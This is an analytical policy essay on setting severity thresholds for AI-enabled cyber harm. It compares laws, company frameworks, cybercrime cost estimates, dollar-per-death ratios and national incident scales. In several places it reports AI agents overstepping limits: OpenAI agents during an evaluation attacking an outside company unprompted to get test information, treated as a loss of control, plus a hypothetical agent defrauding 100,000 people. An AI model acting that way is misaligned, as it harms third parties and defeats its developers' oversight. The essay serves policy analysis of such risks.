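This reaction makes sense if the incident is treated as evidence about future harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst had estimated a 2 percent chance each year that AI agents would attack an outside company on their own, and that one in 100 such attacks would cost $10 billion. The expected loss would be $2 million a year. After the break-in, the 2 percent estimate would be hard to defend, and raising it to 50 percent would increase the expected loss to $50 million a year, although the incident itself cost very little. An event can therefore change the estimated probability of harm while adding almost nothing to the record of past losses.

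Hundreds of agents attacked a real company and did little lasting damage, but this would be more reassuring if they had been trying to do damage. They appear to have wanted information about a test, so the small loss is little evidence of what they could have destroyed. The incident is also only weak evidence that agents would choose a more harmful aim, and the one-in-100 figure in the example should not rise just because the 2 percent did.

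### Ranking the four by loss

Binance and Hugging Face meet opposite parts of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk:

| Incident | Over $1 billion in lost or damaged property | AI acting without human oversight or outside its developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| Binance | Yes | No |
| Jaguar Land Rover | Probably not | No |
| CrowdStrike | Probably not | No |
| Hugging Face | No sign of it | Very likely |

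The act requires both conditions, so none of the four would qualify. But its separate duty to report safety incidents does not always depend on a loss. For example, an incident is reportable if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in meets this description, because it happened during an evaluation, though not one meant to provoke an attack on another company.

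Ranking the four incidents by loss would put Binance first and Hugging Face last, with CrowdStrike, an accident, above the attack that stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for weeks. An insurer might find that order useful, but it would mislead a developer setting a capability threshold, because a dollar figure alone doesn't show whether an incident involved theft, lost production, an accident, or an ability that has not yet done much damage. Only the Hugging Face incident, which has no loss figure, shows what AI agents did without instructions.

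## Counting one incident or a year of incidents

Ordinary cybercrime costs the world far more each year than any famous attack has. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the total at about $500 billion a year, so a rise of 2 percent would do as much financial damage as NotPetya. That rise would not count under California's SB 53, whose $1 billion threshold applies only to harm from a single incident. A developer deciding whether to release a model has good reason to count the yearly total as well. But $1 billion is too low a threshold for a yearly total, since ordinary cybercrime costs that much in less than a day.

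### How AI could make ordinary crime cheaper

*Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta, 2026) describes an earlier period when cybercrime became easier. Specialists began selling services such as writing malware and negotiating ransoms, so criminals with little technical skill could take part, and the number of attacks rose. Most cybercriminals had avoided disrupting essential services such as hospitals, but such disruption became common.

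AI could have a similar effect on fraud. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), scammers use it to imitate voices and to hold thousands of conversations, each of which seems unique to its victim. The report counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint on average. Fake investments accounted for $632 million of the losses. Sixteen complaints involved ransomware, and none of those reported a loss.

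Reported AI-related losses in one year, $893 million, were already close to SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but they came from thousands of separate crimes. The figure doesn't measure how much AI added to losses, because some of these scams would have succeeded without it and the FBI thinks many other victims did not realise that AI was involved.

### Where the $500 billion comes from

Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of the cost of cybercrime and built their own from three sources, two of which were surveys. They extrapolated the survey results to the whole world by assuming that losses are proportional to GDP.

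| Part of the total | Yearly cost | Source | Main guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses and repairs at businesses and public bodies | $200 billion | British government survey of 2,180 businesses | A year's attacks cost three times as much as the worst one |
| Money lost by individuals | $200 billion | Survey of about 10,000 American adults in 2020 | The six crimes in the survey are 30 percent of the total |
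| Prevention | $100 billion | Market researchers' figures for security spending | Half of that spending is for prevention |

The British survey implies that the worst attack of the year cost the average business $726, counting the many businesses that lost nothing. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by three to include other attacks, by 1.4 million businesses, by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by 32 to get from Britain to the world:

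$$\$726 \times 3 \times 1.4\text{ million} \times 1.8 \times 32 \approx \$176\text{ billion}$$

They round this to $200 billion. The factor of three is a judgment. If only the worst attack cost anything, the factor would be one and the total $59 billion. If every attack cost as much as the worst, the factor would be about 20 and the total $1.2 trillion.

The figure for individuals is also uncertain. More than three-quarters of the average loss in the American survey came from bank and card fraud, which only about 110 respondents reported. The calculation also assumes that the survey's six crimes make up 30 percent of cybercrime against individuals, although the same report gives their share in 2024 as 14 percent. Using 14 percent would raise the estimate of individual losses to about $440 billion and the total to about $740 billion.

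Lukosiute and colleagues give a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, which seems about right for evidence like this. They leave out lost revenue, stolen trade secrets, damage to reputations, psychological harm and threats to national security, so the full cost to society is probably higher. But a survey may miss money that some victims later get back from a bank or insurer.

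### Why the FBI's total is so much lower

Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the global estimate. Most of them were American, and the FBI records mainly the money they lost directly, not what they spent on repairs or prevention. A former head of the FBI's complaint centre said only 10 to 12 percent of victims file a complaint. Multiplying $16.6 billion by ten to include unreported crime and by 3.8 to include the rest of the world gives about $630 billion. If 90 percent of losses were reported, the result would be $70 billion.

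The gap is widest for ransomware. The FBI recorded $32 million in ransomware losses in 2025, from more than 3,600 complaints. Jaguar Land Rover reported about $260 million in exceptional costs from one attack that year. The FBI says its figure normally excludes lost business, staff time and repairs, and that some victims report no amount.

The Consumer Federation of America gives a higher estimate of American losses to online crime, $148 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Scaled up by GDP, that would be more than $500 billion worldwide. But the Federation built its estimate on the FBI's data, so it is not an independent check.

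### How small a rise equals one NotPetya

The table shows how much yearly cybercrime would have to rise to add a given amount of harm.

| Extra harm in a year | If crime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (SB 53's level) | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion (NotPetya) | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $100 billion (a near-worst-case worm) | 100% | 20% | 10% |
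| $200 billion (OpenAI's "hundreds of billions") | 200% | 40% | 20% |

Cybercrime costs an estimated $500 billion a year, which is about one NotPetya a week. The comparison is rough because NotPetya's $10 billion is largely lost sales and profits, which the yearly estimate mostly leaves out. Including them would increase the yearly total and reduce the required rise.

Halstead and Righetti's risk model suggests that AI help with powerful exploits would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from worms. A 0.2 to 2 percent rise in ordinary cybercrime would add the same amount. A developer who tests only for the ability to write such exploits could therefore miss equal harm from an AI model that makes email fraud slightly more profitable.

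### A yearly sum set against $1 billion

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies this kind of reasoning to a particular model. Anterola and colleagues divide cybercrime into ten types and apply their formula (attempts times success rate times harm per success) to each. For phishing, which means tricking people into giving up their passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10 percent succeed at a cost of $10,000 each. That comes to $80 billion. They then assume that AI adds 16 million attempts with a 12 percent success rate:

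$$16\text{ million} \times 0.12 \times \$10{,}000 = \$19.2\text{ billion}$$

The sum for all ten types is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public service. This is 68 times SB 53's $1 billion threshold. The developer's safeguards would have to remove more than 98 percent of the exposure that comes with public access to bring the sum below that threshold.

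Phishing, simple malware, email fraud and ransomware against small businesses, which have little to do with advanced hacking, account for 73 percent of the $67.9 billion. Anterola and colleagues measure hacking ability with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts. By their method, a model that never completed it would still add $49.9 billion. If such models were already public, releasing Mythos Preview would add only the remaining $18 billion. The dollar estimate also doesn't help decide where to set the capability threshold, since even the weaker model's figure is far above $1 billion. They propose setting it at the first full completion of the simulated attack, but they justify this by the jump in ability, not by the dollar figure.

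They acknowledge that the numbers of attempts, success rates and costs are their own guesses, which they adjusted so that the ten types add up to Lukosiute and colleagues' $500 billion. For compromises of systems on a national scale, they assume 12 attempts a year, a 10 percent success rate and $10 billion in harm from each success. That implies slightly more than one attack as costly as NotPetya every year, which is hard to believe. This hardly affects the $67.9 billion, because they assume that AI adds almost nothing to such attacks, but it shows that the breakdown is not evidence of how often each type occurs.

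The calculation could be too high because it leaves out any benefit defenders get from AI. If better defences cancelled all the extra harm from the simpler crimes, about $18 billion would remain. It could also be too low, because it applies the higher success rate only to the additional attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of existing phishing attempts from 10 to 12 percent, phishing alone would add $35 billion instead of $19 billion.

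Anterola and colleagues also warn that their yearly sum and SB 53's figure measure different things. Most of the sum comes from small crimes that "never approach single-incident catastrophe", so they use $1 billion only as a reference for scale. Even this use may be inappropriate, because a limit of $1 billion a year would be 0.2 percent of existing cybercrime, and many useful technologies, including email, have surely helped criminals more than that.

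### The case for single events

Harm that arrives all at once can be worse than the same amount spread over a year. If ransomware disrupts 40 neighbouring hospitals on the same day, ambulances may have nowhere to take patients, which is unlikely if the attacks are spread over the year. Companies that repair computer systems also have limited staff and may not be able to help every victim at once. Ordinary fraud does great harm too, but it is spread through the year, and banks and police deal with it every day.

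Single events are also much easier to trace to a cause. Investigators can examine the code and logs from one attack and may be able to tell whether an AI model wrote the exploit. They can't trace a 2 percent rise in crime this way. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26 percent between 2024 and 2025, to $20.9 billion, but it isn't clear from the total how much of the increase was due to AI, better reporting or a few very large scams. Lukosiute and colleagues accept that crime totals are too uncertain to reveal AI's effect. They suggest that a permanent panel of experts watch for other signs, such as AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in the number of people working for scam operations.

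Whether a threshold counts one incident or a year of incidents matters for the law. A company can describe a single incident in a scenario, and a regulator can later compare the scenario with what happened. But a company could dispute almost any claim that its model had raised annual worldwide fraud by a certain percentage.

### The case for totals

A victim is harmed just as much whether or not the same criminal robbed anyone else that day. A dollar lost to fraud may even hurt more than a dollar lost in a famous attack. Merck reported $670 million in losses from NotPetya and remained a large, profitable company. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to cybercrime in 2025, and 12,444 of them lost more than $100,000 each, which many retired people have no way to earn back.

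A strict single-incident rule can leave out an enormous amount of harm. If a model let criminals carry out an extra two million scams a year, each taking $50,000, victims would lose $100 billion a year. That is a hundred times SB 53's level, but no single scam would come close to it. This harm is hard to trace to a model, which is a reason to be careful about penalties but not a good reason for a developer to leave it out of a forecast.

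Some frameworks already allow for harm that accumulates across many incidents. Meta lists widespread economic damage from scams among the outcomes it wants to prevent, which makes sense only if many small losses can add up to a severe one. Lukosiute and colleagues argue that the EU Code of Practice could also cover a large increase in smaller attacks, because it does not require a single catastrophic event. This is a fair reading of the Code's term "large-scale", but the Code also uses the word "sophisticated", which does not describe most phishing well.

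### When many attacks are one incident

The choice between measuring single incidents and annual totals depends partly on what counts as one incident. NotPetya is easy to count as one because it spread from a single release. But if two gangs use the same AI model to rob different people, the shared tool doesn't make their crimes one incident.

AI agents could create cases between these two. Suppose someone tells an agent to steal as much money as it can, and over six months it defrauds 100,000 people of $20,000 each without further instructions. The thefts total $2 billion, but they reach SB 53's $1 billion level only if they count as one incident rather than 100,000.

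The same problem arose after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers disputed whether the two plane strikes were one insured event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, largely because the policies defined the event differently, whereas SB 53 does not define an incident.

Attacks could sensibly count as one incident if they follow from one decision and stopping one operation would stop them all. The agent's thefts would then be one incident, since shutting the agent down would end them. The two gangs' crimes would be more than one, because arresting one gang would leave the other free to continue.

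The definition matters less when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, because that is also a single decision and it makes possible all the later misuse by both gangs and the agent. The developer should therefore add up the harm the release would cause beyond what criminals could do with other tools, however many incidents it involves. A threshold of $10 billion a year would give that extra harm the same weight as one NotPetya. Crime statistics could not show whether a model had reached this threshold, so the developer would have to rely on tests of how much the model helps with common crimes and with rare, difficult attacks.

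## Money, disruption or deaths as the measure of severity

Which past incident looks worst depends on whether severity means money lost, services disrupted or people killed. NotPetya probably cost more than any other attack, Colonial Pipeline affected far more people than the Ukrainian blackouts did, and hospital ransomware is most firmly linked to deaths. Laws and frameworks that give numbers set one threshold for money and another for deaths, and an event counts if it reaches either. This implies an exchange rate between dollars and lives, which in California's SB 53 is $20 million per death.

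### How the incidents compare

Many totals shrink if they include only property losses, so the table has two columns for the $1 billion threshold that California, New York, xAI and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework use.

| Incident | Estimated loss | Disruption | Deaths | Total loss over $1 billion? | Property loss over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Shipping, drug production, banks and hospitals, for days or weeks | None known | Yes | Possibly |
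| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion for large US companies, perhaps $15 billion worldwide | 8.5 million computers | No estimate | Yes | Probably not |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion stolen | Customers locked out for a few days | None known | Yes | Yes |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | About $2.5 billion | Car production stopped for about five weeks | None known | Yes | Probably not |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Mostly $0.5 billion to $4 billion; one forecast of $8 billion | At least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts | None reported | Borderline | Probably not |
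| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | Fuel shortages across the Southeast for over a week | None known | No | No |
| Stuxnet, about 2009 | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges | Slightly slower enrichment at one plant | None known | No | No |
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Tens of millions of dollars at most | 225,000 customers without power for three to six hours | None known | No | No |
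| Ukraine's grid, 2016 | About $5 million | Part of the Kyiv region, for about an hour | None known | No | No |
| Triton, 2017 | No estimate | One petrochemical plant | None known | No sign | No sign |
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | No estimate | A turbine at one small plant | None known | No sign | No sign |
| Synnovis, 2024 | Unclear | Over 11,000 appointments and procedures delayed | One, with the attack a contributing factor | No sign | No sign |
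| 74 attacks on US hospitals, 2016 to 2021 | Unclear | Patient numbers down 17 to 24 percent in the first week | 69 to 76 Medicare patients in total | No sign for any one attack | No sign for any one attack |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | No estimate | Little lasting damage | None known | No sign | No sign |

No single cyber incident is known to have killed more than 50 people. None has come close to the "hundreds of billions" of dollars or "thousands" of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, or to the tens of billions of pounds that the UK's National Risk Register classes as catastrophic.

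None of the five incidents usually used as anchors ranks high on deaths. NotPetya ranks high on financial losses, and losses from WannaCry may reach $1 billion. The Colonial Pipeline attack and the attacks on Ukraine's grid stand out only for disruption, and Stuxnet ranks low on all three measures.

This pattern partly reflects what people record. Listed companies have to tell investors about large losses, but nobody routinely looks for extra deaths after a cyberattack.

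### Money

Measuring severity in money lets a developer add up different kinds of harm, such as Merck's ruined computers and Mondelez's missed sales, and compare the total with the cost of a safeguard. The figures also get some outside checking, because auditors examine company accounts and insurers examine claims before paying them.

The most serious objection to measuring severity in money is that losses in rich countries count for more. In one of their estimates for NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti assumed that an infected computer cost about $1,100 in Ukraine and $19,000 in Germany. At those costs, a worm would have to hit about 900,000 computers in Ukraine to cause $1 billion in damage, but only about 53,000 in Germany.

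A developer could report losses as a share of national income next to the dollar total, which seems better than using either measure alone. Ukraine's finance minister claimed that NotPetya cost the country 0.5 percent of its GDP. The same share of American GDP in 2017 would have been nearly $100 billion, so if the minister was right, NotPetya was by this measure a much worse event for Ukraine than the dollar figures suggest. But if losses were measured only as a share of income, a modest theft in a very small country could outrank an attack that harmed millions of people in a large one.

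Measuring severity in money also counts transfers and destruction together. The Binance theft ranks second among the attacks in the table, although the stolen coins still exist. A developer can deal with this fairly easily by recording stolen and destroyed wealth separately and asking who received the stolen part. Laws that combine "damage to" and "loss of" property don't distinguish stolen wealth from destroyed wealth.

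Some harms barely appear in a financial total. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which estimated Jaguar Land Rover's losses, reviewed three attacks in a trial run in 2024. Computer Weekly reports that some of the most talked-about attacks were not the most damaging to the British economy. Its example is the 2023 attack on the file-transfer service MOVEit, which leaked the personal details of some 64 million people from over 2,000 organisations. People reasonably mind when strangers hold their private records, even if they never lose any money, though the public may also have overrated the attack.

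### Disruption

More governments grade cyberattacks by their effects on essential services than by their effects on the economy. *Cyber Incident Classification*, a survey by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), asked states what their grading systems measure. Twenty-four said effects on essential services, 18 said effects on the economy, and 17 said effects on the population.

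Officials also describe the worst cases in these terms. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), planned to warn executives in November 2026 that they might have to explain themselves "when food isn't on shelves, lights aren't on". Prices cannot fully measure that kind of harm. For example, gasoline prices rose only slightly during the Colonial shutdown.

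The difficulty is that disruption has no natural unit. One candidate is person-hours, the number of people affected multiplied by how long they went without a service. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine came to at most 3.4 million person-hours. Colonial's pipeline supplies about 50 million people and stopped for about five and a half days:

$$50\text{ million} \times 132\text{ hours} = 6.6\text{ billion person-hours}$$

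That is nearly 2,000 times the Ukrainian figure, but the fuel shortage was surely not 2,000 times as serious. Most of those 50 million people still had fuel in their tanks, and it is usually easier to put off a drive than to go without electricity. A useful scale should therefore count only people who went without a service, and treat each kind of service separately.

It should also reflect how hard it is to recover. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, give four grades:

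- Regular: the recovery time is predictable with existing resources.
- Supplemented: the recovery time is predictable with additional resources.
- Extended: the recovery time is unpredictable, and the victim needs outside help.
- Not recoverable: recovery is impossible, for example after someone publishes sensitive data.

In 2015, the Ukrainian utilities sent their own staff to close the breakers, so restoring power was probably a "regular" recovery, though repairing their computer systems took much longer. Maersk had to reinstall 49,000 servers and PCs after NotPetya, so its recovery fits "supplemented" or "extended" better.

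The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial companies, uses numerical thresholds to classify computer failures. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists several of them: more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in at least two EU countries, or a financial impact above €100,000.

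These thresholds are far too low for a catastrophe, but a frontier AI framework could use the same form with larger numbers. For example, it could define an attack as severe if more than a million people lost electricity, water or emergency hospital care for over 24 hours. The 2021 Texas blackout would have reached that level, but the Ukrainian blackouts would not have. WannaCry is harder to classify because the infected hospitals kept treating most of their patients.

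A million people and 24 hours are arguably arbitrary thresholds, but so is $1 billion. It matters more whether the numbers separate serious disruption from brief disruption, which is much more common. CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), from a research centre at the University of Maryland, looked at survey data on attacks that flood a service with traffic. Fewer than 1 percent of victims suffered the worst outcome, a complete failure of transactions for several days to weeks. A level without a minimum duration would treat the other 99 percent as potentially catastrophic.

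### Deaths

Deaths carry the most moral weight, and a death counts the same in Kyiv as in London. Counting deaths also allows comparison with biological weapons, where the main concern is mass casualties rather than repair costs.

Anterola and colleagues measure cyberattacks in dollars and biological attacks in casualties, and use a standard dollar value for preventing a death when they need to compare the two. They keep casualties as the main unit for biology because converting them to dollars would add another disputed number. They didn't estimate how many people a biological attack would kill, so they have a method for comparing the two risks but no result yet.

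Deaths are difficult to use as a measure of severity because the cyber record contains so few of them. Even the Medicare study implies only about one death per hospital attack. If a developer ranked past incidents by known deaths alone, NotPetya and the Hugging Face incident would tie at zero.

This is a good reason not to use the record of deaths as a severity anchor, but it doesn't justify leaving deaths out of a severity level. Engineers estimate how many people would die if a dam burst by looking at who lives below it, even if the dam has never failed. A developer can estimate deaths from a blackout or a hospital shutdown in a similar way. The accidental blackout of 2003 killed enough people to pass California's level, so a cyberattack that caused a similar blackout could too, although no past cyberattack is known to have killed that many.

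Using only deaths would still be a mistake. A worm could destroy $100 billion of data and equipment without directly killing anyone, and the loss of jobs and public services would do great harm. Money and disruption cover cases like this, so it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each of the three measures and act when an event reaches any of them.

### How many dollars per death

A law or framework that says "50 deaths or $1 billion" treats the two outcomes as equally serious, at least for deciding whether the rule applies. Dividing the money by the deaths gives an implied value per death:

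$$\frac{\$1\text{ billion}}{50} = \$20\text{ million}$$

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department uses this number to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

| Document | Money | Deaths | Implied value per death | Compared with $14.2 million |
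|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | $1 billion | 50 | $20 million | 1.4 times |
| xAI's framework and the RAISE Act as first passed | $1 billion | 100 | $10 million | 0.7 times |
| UK National Risk Register, catastrophic level | At least £20 billion | 1,000 | £20 million, or about $27 million | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | At least $200 billion | At least 2,000 | $100 million | 7 times |

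A higher value means deaths count more relative to money. The last two rows are very rough because they take phrases such as "hundreds of billions" at their lowest literal value. If OpenAI's "thousands" meant 5,000 people, its ratio would be $40 million. If "hundreds of billions" meant $500 billion and "thousands" meant 2,000, the ratio would be $250 million.

California's ratio is less clear than it looks, because SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death. Suppose preventing a serious injury is worth a tenth as much as preventing a death. At the department's value, 51 serious injuries would then come to about $72 million and 51 deaths to about $724 million, though either would reach the act's casualty level.

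Converting deaths into dollars can also change whether an event counts as catastrophic. At $14.2 million per death, it takes about 70 deaths to reach $1 billion. An attack that killed 60 people would come to $852 million, so a developer who checked only the $1 billion level would conclude that the attack fell short, even though it would exceed the law's casualty level. Developers should therefore compare deaths directly with the casualty level, and convert them only when comparing different risks.

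### Why the ratio need not match

The value of a statistical life comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and is not a price for a particular person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is a sensible way to choose between road barriers, but it doesn't follow that a government should treat 50 deaths in one attack as equal to a $710 million loss.

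Some regulators deliberately give extra weight to large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite the limit for the Dutch nuclear industry, which allows accidents that kill $10 \times N$ people a probability of

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000 \times N^2}\text{ per year}$$

For 10 deaths, $N$ is 1 and the limit is one in 100,000. For 100 deaths, $N$ is 10 and the limit is one in 10 million. An accident that is ten times as deadly therefore has to be a hundred times less likely. A lawmaker who shares this aversion would set the level for deaths lower than the department's value implies.

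Deaths are also irreversible, while a company can often recover lost sales and an insurer can spread the cost of lost property. Koessler and colleagues think it prudent to leave a larger safety margin for irreversible harms. Estimates of money lost are often inflated, as Mi2g's figures for the early worms probably were, so setting the monetary threshold somewhat higher guards against false alarms.

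All these considerations favour a ratio above $14.2 million, so they support California's $20 million but not xAI's $10 million. They may not justify OpenAI's $100 million, though its wording is so loose that the company probably never chose a ratio.

Fixed levels also become outdated. The department's value rose from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million in 2025, or about 3.5 percent a year. If it keeps rising at that rate, it will pass $20 million in about 2035, and California's ratio will then be too low by the department's standard unless lawmakers change it.

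An either/or rule has another weakness, which no choice of ratio can fix. An attack that cost $900 million and killed 45 people would reach neither of California's levels, although it would be worse than one that cost $1.1 billion and killed nobody. A developer could avoid this by adding the two as fractions of their levels:

$$\frac{\text{loss}}{\$1\text{ billion}} + \frac{\text{deaths}}{50}$$

An event would count as severe if the sum exceeded 1. The first attack would score 1.8 and the second 1.1. The loss must not include a dollar value for the deaths, or they would count twice. Some people will dislike making the exchange rate explicit, but the either/or rule already implies the same rate.

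### Government scales for cyberattacks

The US Cyber Incident Severity Schema dates from a 2016 presidential directive. SecurityWeek's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD-41 Describes a National Cyber Incident Response Plan* describes its six levels, numbered from zero to five. CISA's guidelines give the criteria:

| Level | What the incident does |
|---|---|
| 5, Emergency | Poses an imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives |
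| 4, Severe | Is likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national or economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties |
| 3, High | Is likely to have a demonstrable impact on any of these or on public confidence |
| 2, Medium | May affect them |
| 1, Low | Is unlikely to affect them |
| 0, Baseline | Is highly unlikely to affect them, or is inconsequential |

The schema covers all three measures but gives no numbers, and it combines the size of the harm with its likelihood. That suits officials who must respond before they know what an attack will do. DHS's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Annexes* place Level 5 beside the top level for physical disasters, which applies when one needs an extreme amount of federal help.

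The Colonial Pipeline attack was at least Level 3, because it had a demonstrable effect on the economy and public confidence. On the first morning, when nobody knew whether the hackers could control the pipeline, a rating of Level 4 or even Level 5 would have been defensible. An incident's level can therefore fall as investigators learn more, while a loss estimate usually grows as more victims report.

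CISA works out the level by scoring eight attributes, including how deep in the network the attackers got. The depth scale runs from Level 1, the outer edge of a business network, to Level 7, the safety systems that prevent accidents. The Triton attackers reached Level 7, while the Colonial attackers apparently stayed in the business network, at Level 2 or 3. Triton would score higher on this attribute, although Colonial did far more harm. Scoring depth is a reasonable way to give a near miss some weight without counting harm that didn't happen.

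Britain's scale has six categories, with Category 1 the most serious. NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023) defines a Category 1 attack as one that causes sustained disruption of essential services or affects national security, leading to severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. Category 2 covers a serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or a large part of the population. The lower categories depend mainly on the size of the victim, down to a single person in Category 6.

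According to Computer Weekly's *WannaCry borderline national cyber emergency*, an NCSC official, Eleanor Fairfield, called WannaCry a borderline national emergency in 2018 and said that Britain had not yet had a Category 1 attack. The security consultancy IRM (2018) wrote that WannaCry was only Category 2 because nobody died. That cannot be the whole explanation under the current definition, since severe social or economic consequences would be enough for Category 1 without a death.

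The definition of Category 1 doesn't require a minimum number of deaths. The attack on Synnovis disrupted blood testing for months and contributed to one patient's death, so it arguably fits. But officials categorise an attack to decide who should respond, and the hospital trust confirmed the death a year after the attack. A scale for emergencies has to rely on disruption at first, because it takes too long to establish whether an attack contributed to any deaths.

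### A scale for insurers, and a register of national risks

The Cyber Monitoring Centre rates attacks mainly by cost. SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*, by one of the people behind the Centre, argues that many small businesses cannot survive while insurers dispute who carried out an attack, and that a standard scale would help. Merck argued with its insurers over NotPetya for more than five years, which a small company could not afford to do.

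The Centre modelled its scale on the one for hurricanes (Assured, 2025). According to The Independent, it rates an event from 1 to 5 only if the event could cost more than £100 million and affects several organisations. The rating combines the cost to the British economy with how widely the harm spreads. Accounts differ on how the Centre measures spread. Assured describes it as the share of businesses that lose more than a set amount, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* refers to the number of citizens affected. A committee of experts aims to give its rating within 30 days.

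The Jaguar Land Rover attack cost about $2.5 billion, two and a half times California's threshold for a catastrophe, but the Centre put it only in Category 3, the middle of the insurers' scale.

The two British scales differ most on WannaCry. The government put the cost to the NHS at £92 million, just below the Centre's £100 million minimum. Adding other British victims, such as Nissan's factory, would probably bring the total above the minimum, but the rating would still be low. An attack that the NCSC considered almost a national emergency might have been a minor event for insurers. Both ratings could be right, because cancelled operations cost insurers very little even though they matter a great deal to patients.

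A national scale can also miss harm abroad. The two British companies among NotPetya's eight largest known victims, Reckitt Benckiser and WPP, lost about £100 million between them. On those losses alone, one of the most expensive cyberattacks in history would barely qualify for a rating in Britain. Frontier AI companies sell their models worldwide, so their levels should include harm in every country.

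The UK's National Risk Register rates the impact of all kinds of dangers, from floods to pandemics, on five levels. Level 3, or moderate, covers 41 to 200 deaths or costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. Level 4 covers 201 to 1,000 deaths or costs in the billions, and Level 5, or catastrophic, covers more than 1,000 deaths or costs of tens of billions or more. The ratings also take account of other effects, including disruption to essential services.

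SB 53's thresholds of 51 deaths and $1 billion (about £750 million) both fall within the register's Level 3, with the death threshold near the bottom of the range. This is some evidence that the two thresholds are consistent with each other. It also means that British planners would call an event moderate at the point where California calls it catastrophic. The difference matters less than it seems, since the act mostly concerns planning and disclosure. On cost alone, the attack on Jaguar Land Rover would be at Level 4, as would NotPetya if all its damage had been in Britain.

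### When to escalate an AI incident

None of these scales gives any weight to whether AI was involved. Gomez and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. It has eight criteria, which assessors work through in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does a rule exclude it, for example because it was military?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or did the developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, even without proof of harm.
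4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Would containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The assessors escalate the incident, send an alert or discard it, depending on the answers. The number of people affected, the duration and the cost feed into the judgment about severity and are not separate criteria. The assessors do not consider the attacker's intent, because responders rarely know it in time.

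When the researchers tried the procedure on ten incidents, they escalated five, sent alerts for two and discarded three. They say that a campaign in which Chinese state-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure triggered immediate escalation, though it isn't obvious which of the conditions in the third criterion it met. They sent an alert for a badly secured database at Moltbook. Security researchers had got into it in under three minutes and obtained 1.5 million access tokens, but the incident did much less harm than it could have.

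One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Indian authorities had stopped. Nobody had confirmed whether AI played a part. Because assessors ask about AI first, they can drop a potentially deadly case before they consider how bad it could have been.

The tests also exposed a problem with measuring each kind of harm separately. A wave of sexual deepfakes and a pattern of psychological harm to chatbot users both reached Level 3 in several categories but Level 4 in none, and the procedure has no way to add categories together. An either/or rule for money and deaths has the same flaw. The paper nevertheless reports that both cases passed the severity test once the assessors grouped many small harms together. Since neither case reached Level 4, the escalations seem to have depended more on the researchers' judgment than on the written scale.

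Ten incidents is a small sample, and the people who designed the procedure also applied it. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might reach different answers. Still, the third criterion would have produced a sensible result for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's agents had attacked an outside company without being told to, which looks like a loss of control, so assessors would have escalated the incident even though no large loss was known. They would have discarded NotPetya at the first question, because it did not involve AI.

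Gomez and colleagues criticise SB 53's levels for leaving a gap below them. Their example is a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. They prefer graduated thresholds like DORA's. This is a good argument about reporting, where a low threshold adds little burden and gives officials early warning. It is a weaker argument about which harms should stop a company from releasing a model, because almost any widely used product will contribute to some harm on that scale.

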